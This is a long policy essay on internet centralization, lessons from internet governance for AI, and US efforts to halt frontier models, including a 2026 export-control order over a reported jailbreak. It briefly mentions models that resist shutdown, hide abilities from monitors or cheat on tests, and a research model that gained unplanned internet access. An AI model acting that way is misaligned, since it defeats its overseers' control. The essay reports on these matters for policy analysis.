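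Content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to visitors and absorb attacks, also benefit from scale. Cloudflare, the most widely used, handled traffic for about a fifth of all websites in late 2025, according to W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites. Each site counts equally in that figure, regardless of how much traffic it gets.

Defaults matter because most people never change them. Chrome comes installed on most Android phones and Safari on every iPhone. StatCounter, which counts page views on sites that carry its tracking code, put Chrome at roughly 70% and Safari at about 15% worldwide in late 2025. Chrome's share alone adds about 4,900 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, economists' measure of market concentration, far above the 2,500 that marks high concentration. Defaults are only part of the explanation, since Windows comes with Microsoft's Edge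 and most Windows users install Chrome anyway. Nottingham adds that the web's standards have become so complex that few organizations can afford to build a complete browser. Even Microsoft gave up building its own in 2020 and rebuilt Edge on Google's open-source code.

Control of resolvers has mostly stayed spread out because a laptop by default uses the resolver of whatever network it joins, which divides the work among thousands of internet providers. In the early 2020s, Huston's team at APNIC found that roughly 15% of users relied on Google's public resolver, the most popular alternative.

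A browser maker can change that default quickly. In 2020 Mozilla began sending the lookups of Firefox users in the United States to Cloudflare, encrypted so that internet providers couldn't read them. Google added encryption to Chrome the same year but kept each user's existing resolver where that resolver supported it. Google's approach seems better because it hid the lookups from eavesdroppers without moving everyone to one company.

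### What engineers can prevent

Nottingham doubts that standards bodies can do much about these causes, mainly because most of them lie outside any protocol. A dominant firm can build on the internet's protocols as easily as anyone else. If the IETF refused to publish a protocol because it might help such a firm, the firm could still use that protocol. Engineers also lack the economic evidence to judge whether a company is big because it is efficient or because it abuses its position. An open protocol for AI agents would have the same limits.

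Blockchains spread record-keeping among many computers whose owners don't need to trust each other. Nottingham warns that a small group may still write the software or hold most of the voting power.

Where a function can't be divided, he suggests having a body govern it, as ICANN and the CA/Browser Forum do. But he thinks this suits only very limited functions, and that the body may be captured by the companies it governs. Even when several companies provide a function, switching between them can be hard, so he wants engineers to make it easier and to limit what companies in the middle of a connection can see.

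Before HTTPS encryption became normal, a network operator could read and alter the web pages that passed through its equipment, and now it mostly can't. But Nottingham, in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?*, warns that centralization "has a habit of popping up elsewhere". Many websites now let a content delivery network decrypt their traffic, so a few of these companies can read much of what HTTPS hides from everyone else.

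### Two outages in 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service in the Northern Virginia region, lost its entry in the domain name system. Many other AWS services store their records in DynamoDB, so they began to fail too.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that keeps DynamoDB's addresses up to date. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, in separate parts of the region, apply them. On the night of the disruption, one copy was running very late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy applied a much newer plan. The late copy then overwrote the newer plan with its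 old one. The other copy, in a routine clean-up of old plans, deleted the old plan that was now in use. This left DynamoDB's main address pointing to nothing, and engineers had to fix it by hand.

AWS ran three copies so that a failure in one place wouldn't stop the others. But all three ran the same program and changed the same records, so a flaw in that program could defeat the precaution.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the system that starts new virtual machines had built up such a backlog that it couldn't recover without help. AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 the following afternoon, fourteen and a half hours after it began. InfoQ (2025) reports that most services in AWS's most popular region had problems. The messaging app Signal stopped working for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. Some customers in other regions couldn't sign in to AWS's control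 panel because part of the sign-in system depended on the Virginia region.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November began with a change to the permissions on a database. Afterwards, a query that compiled a list of signals for detecting bots started returning duplicate rows. The list normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit of Cloudflare's traffic software. The software crashed when Cloudflare distributed the new list across its network.

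Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers had changed only part of the database, so every five minutes the system produced either a good or a bad list at random. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. The monitoring firm ThousandEyes (2025) detected failures from about 11:30 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. CyberInsider (2025) reports that the outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including X. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019, and ThousandEyes reported another on 5 December.

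Customers who wanted to switch Cloudflare off during the outage often couldn't. Most couldn't log in to its control panel because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. Those who bypassed Cloudflare risked losing its protection from attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) advised companies to find out who had approved their emergency changes and whether any temporary workarounds were still in place.

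Both outages were accidents, but they indicate how much a government or an intruder could disrupt by gaining control of one such company.

### The case for concentration

Large providers have also made many websites safer and more reliable. Suppose a thousand shops each run their own server and lose 20 hours a year to faults. If they all move to a provider that fails for five hours a year, every shop gains 15 hours. But the shops now all close at the same time, so their customers can't go to another one. The move is still worthwhile for clothes shops, but it might not be for pharmacies, because people may urgently need one to be open when another is closed.

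Size also improves security. Attackers can knock a website offline by sending it more traffic than its connection can carry. In 2025 Cloudflare reported blocking an attack that peaked at 29.7 terabits per second, about 3,000 times the capacity of a 10-gigabit connection. Few businesses could withstand that alone, but a very large network can spread the traffic over data centres around the world. Large email providers have a similar advantage against spam because they can detect the same message arriving in thousands of mailboxes.

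Sometimes the same feature is both useful and dangerous. Cloudflare sends its bot-detection list to its whole network every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. That speed also spread the faulty list everywhere. Testing each list on a few machines first would probably have contained the failure, though it would have slightly delayed the blocking of new bots.

Nottingham therefore asks whether customers can switch providers or use two at once, rather than treating concentration as good or bad for reliability in general. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach those copies. Extra copies cost money, so some customers depend on a single region by choice. But Signal's users have no say in where Signal runs its servers.

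### Have the remedies worked?

Mastodon is a social network of thousands of independently run servers, whose users can follow each other through an open protocol called ActivityPub. It had roughly 750,000 monthly users in February 2026, according to *Growth of the Fediverse (20260222)* (2026), although that count relies on a single tracker and jumps when the tracker discovers more servers. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) notes that newcomers from commercial platforms tend to choose the largest server, and cites an earlier finding that 10% of the servers had 52% of the users. Users are unevenly distributed, but the network is far from being controlled by one company.

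Mastodon's developers have few resources to attract more people. Their organization took in €2.2 million in 2024, and fewer than 1% of users donated regularly. Mastodon (2026) describes a team overwhelmed by feedback, with 4,300 unresolved issues in its public tracker, many about how hard the software is to use.

Bluesky is larger, with 10.4 million monthly users of its app in June 2026. It runs on the AT Protocol, which lets people move to another host without losing their posts or followers, but almost nobody has done so. *Rotation Key Census, December 2025* (Rob, 2025) examined 4.1 million recently active accounts. Excluding accounts copied from other networks, 99.7% were on the company's own servers and about 12,000 were elsewhere.

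Rob's figure is a much better guide to where people are than a larger count that appears to contradict it. gui.do's *AT Protocol PLC Directory Counter* found in April 2026 that about 23 million of the 87 million identities ever registered were outside Bluesky's servers. But about 22 million of those were bot accounts on one host, and the total also includes deleted accounts.

Hosting a few Bluesky accounts takes little storage, but *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that running a relay, which collects posts from the entire network, takes substantial computing power. Christine Lemmer-Webber, who helped write ActivityPub, argued in an essay summarized by Willison (2024) that Bluesky is designed for operators to keep a full copy of the network, which already exceeded five terabytes. A Mastodon server mainly stores posts from accounts its users follow. Bluesky's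 design makes searching easier but favors operators with more money.

The cost isn't prohibitive. Blacksky, a community founded by and for Black users, runs its own relay, hosting and moderation, with technical help from Bluesky. The Dutch institute Waag moved its account to a European host and found the process easy. But Waag's *Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky* points out that Bluesky still runs the standard feed and has the most influence over moderation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Decentralized Social Media Platforms* explains that accounts also depend on an identity directory that Bluesky operates. In 2025 Bluesky announced plans to hand the directory to an independent Swiss association.

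Data portability matters most when the old host refuses to cooperate. On the AT Protocol, a user can then move only with a recent backup and a personal key, both set up beforehand. Rob found such a key on 157 of the 4.09 million accounts on Bluesky's servers, about one in 26,000. People may see no reason to prepare while Bluesky treats them well, so the low number doesn't prove that portability is useless. But if Bluesky began blocking departures, nearly all its users would be stuck.

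Since 2018, EU law has given people a right to take their data elsewhere. This has done little to weaken network effects in social networks, because someone who leaves Facebook with a copy of their posts still leaves behind the friends who read them.

The EU's Digital Markets Act makes some large companies connect to their competitors. Meta must let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger if they ask. The duty has covered messages and files between two people since March 2024, and group chats and calls are to follow in stages. Users can choose whether to take part, and Meta must preserve the encryption it gives its own users.

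Meta didn't announce WhatsApp's first two connections, with the small apps BirdyChat and Haiku, until November 2025, 20 months after the duty took effect. Signal and Threema, two better-known competitors, had already declined because they feared that connecting would weaken their users' privacy. A legal duty on the dominant company therefore doesn't guarantee that its strongest competitors will want to connect. The duty also doesn't cover social networks, although the Act requires the European Commission to consider extending it to them.

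The Act's rules on defaults worked faster. In March 2024 Apple began showing iPhone users in the EU a list of browsers to choose from, and Mozilla later reported that daily Firefox users on iPhones had roughly doubled in Germany and France. Firefox started from a small base, and Safari stayed far ahead. Still, someone can pick a browser in a few seconds without persuading anyone else to switch, whereas a person who leaves WhatsApp for BirdyChat can reach only friends who have agreed to receive messages from outside WhatsApp.

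## How far does the comparison between the internet and advanced AI hold?

People who have worked on internet governance for decades disagree about how much it can teach us about AI. Milton Mueller, the historian of ICANN, doubts that the two are separate subjects. He argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that "AI" is a loose name for many uses of computing, all of which rely on the same devices, networks, data and software.

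In a later version of the argument, Mueller examines five proposals for governing AI. He concludes that real authority over AI's capabilities would require control of all four ingredients, or "total control of distributed computing". He thinks such control would concentrate power dangerously and threaten free expression and competition. He would rather regulate particular uses, which might mean regulating hiring software under hiring law.

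Mueller has this preference partly because he thinks the danger is low. According to Georgia Tech, where he teaches, he believes fears that AI could wipe out humanity are misplaced. But rules about particular uses work mainly on people who obey the law. Someone who steals a model to carry out cyberattacks is already breaking the law, and another rule about its use wouldn't stop them.

Mueller's claim that control must be total also goes too far. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* describes the compute used for AI as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find a large data centre, manufacturers can refuse to supply it, and both can count its chips. *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance?*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, reports that about one in 400,000 chips produced is an AI chip. That figure dates from 2024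 and the share must have risen since, but rules for AI chips would still leave nearly every phone and laptop unaffected.

Mueller's argument is stronger for models that are already public. He told Hendrix that a country that doesn't want the Chinese model DeepSeek can do little about it, because anyone can copy it. Mark Datysgeld, in a comment under CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, points out that useful open-weight models run on an ordinary consumer graphics card and that copies are on hard drives all over the world. Governments could remove them only by policing people's own computers.

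### What the internet had in its favor

Charles Mok, a former internet entrepreneur who now serves on ICANN's nominating committee, doubts that anyone could repeat the internet's good fortune. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he credits it to "the right time, the right place, and the right people". The US government wanted to hand over the internet's central lists, and engineers had spent years arguing about how to run them. Each domain name had to lead to one place, so registries could charge for names, and ICANN's share of the fees paid for its open meetings. People also wanted a single internet, but Mok doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most governments would like more AI systems to choose from, including their own.

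Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, notes that public money built the internet's foundations, while private firms built AI's. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024. The United States could give up its role in managing the root of the domain name system, but no government has a comparable role in frontier AI to give up. To split control of AI, governments would have to take power from companies, which is much harder than giving away their own.

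Kim still thinks governments can set terms for a technology they didn't build. In the 1990s governments didn't run the laboratories that made genetically modified organisms, but they decided which ones could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe.

Konstantinos Komaitis, who spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, is more hopeful about copying the internet's institutions. In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023), he drew three lessons: let everyone with a stake take part, include poorer countries from the start, and give civil society a voice. He sounded gloomier after the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. In *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026), he observes that governments fought over censorship and privacy but shared the aim of connecting their networks. He sees no such shared aim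 in AI and finds the United States and China reluctant to make collective commitments. He still wants companies, engineers and civil society to share responsibility with governments, not just advise them.

In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM), Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf of Google, one of the internet's original designers, call for an "IETF for AI" and for neutral registries to assign identifiers to models and AI agents. The comparison works well for registries, because two agents with the same identifier would cause the same confusion as two websites with the same name. But a registry has power only over people who need an identifier, and a company that trains a dangerous model in secret doesn't need one.

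*From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats ICANN as a success by the standards of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and forests. One of her principles is that penalties should start small and grow with repeated offences. The paper's example is the community's power to pressure ICANN and finally remove its board, but this punishes the people who run the system. Ostrom was mainly concerned with users who break the rules, such as a farmer who takes too much water. An AI agreement would need a penalty for abandoning it, whereas ICANN needs none for abandoning the root because anyone who does so loses contact with everyone else.

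### Other precedents

The internet is one of several possible models for governing AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) considers nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering as well as the internet. He looks at whether people agreed on norms, whether there was something physical to control, and how well governments worked with the private sector.

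Genetic engineering shows how much norms can achieve. In the early 1970s, scientists worried that modified microbes might cause cancer, so researchers everywhere paused some experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and even many of its signatories ignored it. The geneticists were a fairly small group who agreed about the danger, whereas AI developers disagree about how dangerous their work is.

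Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, but determined users got it anyway and American firms lost sales. Nuclear controls worked better because they focused on things inspectors could track, such as fissile material and weapons tests.

Vermeer warns against relying on control of software or model weights. This seems right for leaked weights, but less so for weights a company still holds. A good programmer could write encryption software from a published paper, but rebuilding a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute.

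Vermeer would use internet-style governance, led by the private sector, only for AI that poses minimal risk. The US government paid for much of the early internet but left most decisions to engineers, and few people then saw it as a threat to human safety. He thinks nuclear governance is a better guide if AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also reports objections to the nuclear comparison, namely that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that private actors play a much larger part in it than in nuclear technology.

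### Copies, failures, speed and numbers

Copying a model's weights gives someone power that copying the root zone doesn't. The root's private signing key is a better counterpart for weights, because it too is a secret that a thief could misuse. But ICANN can replace a stolen key, and updated resolvers will then reject signatures made with the stolen one, whereas a company can't make stolen weights stop working.

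The internet's managers have been able to fix many failures afterwards. Amazon recovered from its 2025 outage, and browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar. Some of the harm was permanent, because the intruder had already read people's private emails. Many AI failures are also fixable, because a company can withdraw a faulty hosted model. But if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, withdrawing the model wouldn't stop an epidemic. Most of the checks on ICANN work after it has made a decision, and similar checks on an AI company would come too late if it had already released dangerous model weights.

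AI is also changing much faster than the internet did. Bucknall and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol had over 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected machines. The handover of the root took eighteen years. Kim adds that AI companies often discover what a model can do only after building it, so slow negotiations may produce rules for the wrong dangers.

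A quick response is still possible if someone already has the power to act, as Mozilla had over eMudhra's certificates. An AI agreement could likewise specify in advance who may halt a model and what evidence they would need.

Having fewer parties should make an agreement on AI easier to maintain than one on the internet. The internet has tens of thousands of networks, but only a few companies train the leading AI models or make their chips. Suppose that an agreement fails if anyone breaks it, and that each party independently has a 90% chance of complying. The agreement then has a 59% chance of surviving with five parties, but only about a 0.5% chance with fifty.

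But when there are only a few parties, each may be too important to punish. Even Google had to remove Symantec gradually, because so many websites used its certificates. Punishing the United States or China for breaking an AI agreement would be far harder.

### The reward for leaving

Invented numbers can help show why countries keep using the common root without being forced to. Suppose using the common root is worth 3 to a country and using a root of its own is worth 0. A country that leaves by itself loses 3, so it stays.

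Now suppose several AI developers agree not to carry out a risky kind of training. Each gets 3 while they all comply and 2 if they all break the agreement. A developer that breaks it alone gets 4, because it gains a lead, and a developer that still complies after the others have stopped gets 1.

| One party's choice | Root, others stay | Root, others have moved to a new one | AI agreement, others comply | AI agreement, others break it |
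|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or comply | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Leave alone, follow the others, or break the agreement | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

With the root, the best choice is to do what everyone else is doing, but each AI developer does better by breaking the agreement no matter what the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all the developers would still prefer the outcome where everyone keeps the agreement (a payoff of 3) to the one where everyone breaks it (a payoff of 2).

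A penalty can change the result. If the others detect a violation with probability p and impose a penalty of 2, breaking the agreement alone is worth 4 − 2p on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping it only if p is above 50%. To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. A penalty of 4 would lower the threshold to 25%. With a penalty of 0.5, cheating would still be worth 3.5 even if the others always detected it.

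Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, makes essentially this last point in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and promised research on the systems a credible pause would need. The group replied that even reliable detection of violations wouldn't help if nobody could enforce a pause agreement against a powerful government. It had once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that working out what to do was much easier than getting rival states to commit.

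The threat that everyone else will stop complying may be enough to deter a developer from cheating. For example, complying might bring a payoff of 3 a year, while cheating brings 4 in the first year and 2 a year after the others retaliate. The cheater would be ahead after one year, level after two and behind after three. But the threat works only if the others notice quickly and a year's lead doesn't bring a lasting advantage.

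Fear of an accident could also make restraint worthwhile. Suppose a developer values a catastrophe at −10. If it thinks cheating has a 10% chance of causing one, it expects a payoff of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from cheating, so it complies without any threat of punishment. If it puts the chance at 5%, it expects 3.3 and cheats. The least worried developer can therefore undermine an agreement that everyone else would keep voluntarily, which supports Vermeer's emphasis on shared norms.

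### Which lessons carry over

The internet's methods of custody carry over best, because they don't depend on rivals keeping a promise. A company already wants to protect its weights from thieves, and can use quorums and tamper-resistant hardware as ICANN does. It has much less reason to limit what its own executives can do with the weights, so outsiders may have to insist on those limits.

Transparency also carries over to AI, but it will be harder to achieve. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, whereas a developer can train a model without needing anyone else to accept it. Inspectors would have to look for secret training, which might be harder to detect if developers spread the work over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes technical progress that could let them do so.

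The browser makers' power over certificate authorities also shows how rules can be enforced. An AI agreement would need someone with similar power over something developers can't do without, and chips are the most promising candidate.

The internet's reliance on voluntary adherence transfers poorly to advanced AI. It worked for the basic protocols because anyone who refused them was cut off, but it has worked less well when much of the benefit goes to other people. Bucknall and colleagues note that only about half of internet users have IPv6, the newer addressing system that engineers standardized in 1998, and that a defense against false routing announcements has only recently reached 50% coverage. Those upgrades merely cost money, while restraint in AI could also let a competitor get ahead.

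## Who can switch off a frontier model today?

Restraint among AI developers is mostly voluntary, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two advanced models. On 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

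Anthropic switched the model off for everyone because it had no quick way to block only foreigners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. The order covered a French engineer living in Ohio but not an American on holiday in France. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the recalled model. Its other models remained available.

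### The reported flaw

Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, and the dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around them. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarizes, a US company told senior officials that researchers had found one, which supposedly gave them the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that officials described their evidence only verbally.

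Anthropic's account is much less alarming. The company says the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

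Outsiders could have judged whether the flaws were new or already known if the government had published its evidence. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but it admitted that probably no company can prevent every jailbreak, and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one. That is a good objection to this order, but it doesn't address what the government should do when someone finds a universal jailbreak.

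### Export controls on a chatbot

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which normally governs the sale of goods and know-how abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

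The letter cites two powers, according to Mayer Brown. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Using these powers against a hosted model was new, as earlier controls had covered only a model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, suggesting that existing law didn't cover it. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department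 had exceeded its authority.

The secrecy also harmed the government. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security reports speculation that officials were singling the company out. The Commerce Department could have answered that speculation by publishing its concerns and explaining what Anthropic had to fix.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter included no such exemption for Fable 5. The same day, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The request was formally voluntary, but any developer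 that had just seen Anthropic lose two models had good reason to agree.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

### How this differs from the old power over the root

The same department used to approve every change to the domain name root, but in practice that power was more limited. Officials normally acted only on requests that ICANN had checked, and if they did nothing, every existing domain kept working. No other body had to propose or check the June 2026 order, and Anthropic had to turn the models off as soon as it arrived.

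Formally, the government could have told Verisign to delete a domain without involving ICANN, so in both cases it could act alone. Domain owners relied mainly on custom and publicity for protection. A deletion would have been public, and cached DNS answers would have given people some time to object before most names stopped working. Anthropic's users learned of the order only after it had taken effect, and the government didn't publish it or give reasons. The one obvious way to appeal was a lawsuit, and few lawsuits finish in 18 days.

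The government also seems never to have used its power over the root to overrule ICANN. The first time it used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, the cutoff affected a large share of that model's users worldwide.

The order was effective because Anthropic controls the only authorized copies of its models. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone who already had a copy could have kept using the model even after the company took down its download page. The Commerce Secretary also has little authority over the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. A business that fears another sudden order therefore has a reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, and if many do so, the next order will have less effect.

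### Two bills

Anthropic objected to how the government used its power, but not to the government having that power. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the U.S. aircraft safety regulator. In its statement, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

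On 23 July members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would put the power to halt a model into law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. In a press release from Lieu's office, one supporter points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. The bill would require developers to build a way to do so and let the government order them to use it.

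Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and others. It would create a wider system of safety plans, audits and incident reports, with emergency orders as a last resort.

The table compares the orders the government could issue under two U.S. House bills, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
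|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Who can receive it | Companies offering a hosted AI system that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year | Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations |
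| Trigger | A serious incident that has already occurred | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one (renewable) |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court in Washington within 60 days | Hearing held by the Secretary; trial court in Washington for final orders |
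| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

Under the Kill Switch Act, an incident counts if a model resists a lawful shutdown or hides its abilities or actions from a monitor. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage also counts. So does "loss of control", which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, the definition would include a coding assistant that cheats on a test its user has set. The response has to be proportionate, so officials probably couldn't shut down a model for that, but the definition gives them a lot of discretion.

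The jailbreak reported in June would probably not have counted, because finding minor flaws in software isn't on the list. But the bill leaves other laws as they are, so the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter. The review process is also weak. If the Secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition fails, and the order stays in force while the company goes to court.

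### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards for developers. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must hear the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order must describe what creates the danger and what would end the restrictions. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the evidence and show that it supports the order.

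A final order requires a written finding, which the Secretary must publish except for sensitive details. Renewing the order requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. Anthropic would have learned far more under these rules than it did in June.

It would have had less access to the courts, though. No court may review a provisional order until a final order follows, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. A provisional order can last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June order. The government could therefore have repeated the whole June shutdown without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. The Secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order either, although Congress would get a copy within three days.

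Anthropic's main argument might also have failed. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in much the same form from sources other than AI models, so a developer couldn't rely on this exclusion just because a competitor's model finds the same flaws.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary alone issues the provisional order, rules on the developer's objection and issues the final order, until a case reaches court. An example with invented numbers shows what more decision-makers could add. Suppose an official recognizes 70% of real emergencies but also mistakes 10% of harmless reports for emergencies. If any one of three such officials could halt a model, and they judged independently, they would catch 97% of emergencies but also halt the model over 27% of harmless reports. If two of the three had to agree, they would catch 78% of emergencies and act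 on only 3% of harmless reports. A law could keep the Act's two stages but let any one of the three halt a model for a few days and require two to extend the halt.

Under the bill's exclusivity clause, no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except by following this procedure. Any other such order would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

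This would limit the executive branch, but the limit depends on the reason for the order. The June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would benefit from the models. Officials could argue that this ground is separate from catastrophic risk and keep using export controls. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real motive.

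To help the Secretary learn of emergencies, the bill would have the government license independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess whether a developer is adequately controlling catastrophic risks. A developer would have to retain one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding it, but it couldn't halt the model on its own.

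Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, favors this arrangement because Congress wouldn't have to write detailed technical standards into law. But DigiNotar also hired its own auditor, so the arrangement would depend heavily on how strictly the government supervised the verifiers.

Neither bill would do much about weights that people have already downloaded. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer hosted models and earn a lot from them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a developer from publishing weights, and an order would extend to modified versions of the model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else with a copy could keep using it.

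### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for more than an emergency switch. He wants developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and a compulsory wait before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

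The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors ever faster. Amodei suggests that the law set it at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

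Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic's 14-day wait shows. But that wait was less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. One would expect this gap if companies that wait alone lose ground to competitors that don't, which is the main reason for wanting a law.

A law can also protect the companies that ask for it from smaller competitors. Until someone drafts a bill, it is hard to judge whether Amodei's plan would do this. A duty that applies only to the largest developers, like the FRONTIER Act's verification requirement, would cost Anthropic more than it would cost a start-up. If the same duty applied to every developer, it could keep start-ups out of the market, which would benefit Anthropic.

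Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That description may be too sweeping, since Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

Congress has made little visible progress on either July bill. In September, *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, listed the FRONTIER Act as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since July. Amodei was still asking for a federal law at the end of November. If the bills don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. This needn't hurt the bills' chances, since each has sponsors from both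 parties.

### The developers' own switches

Developers' staff carry out a shutdown, whoever has the legal power to order it. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access, Anthropic's employees had to do it. Developers also stop work on their own initiative. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described its safeguards that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

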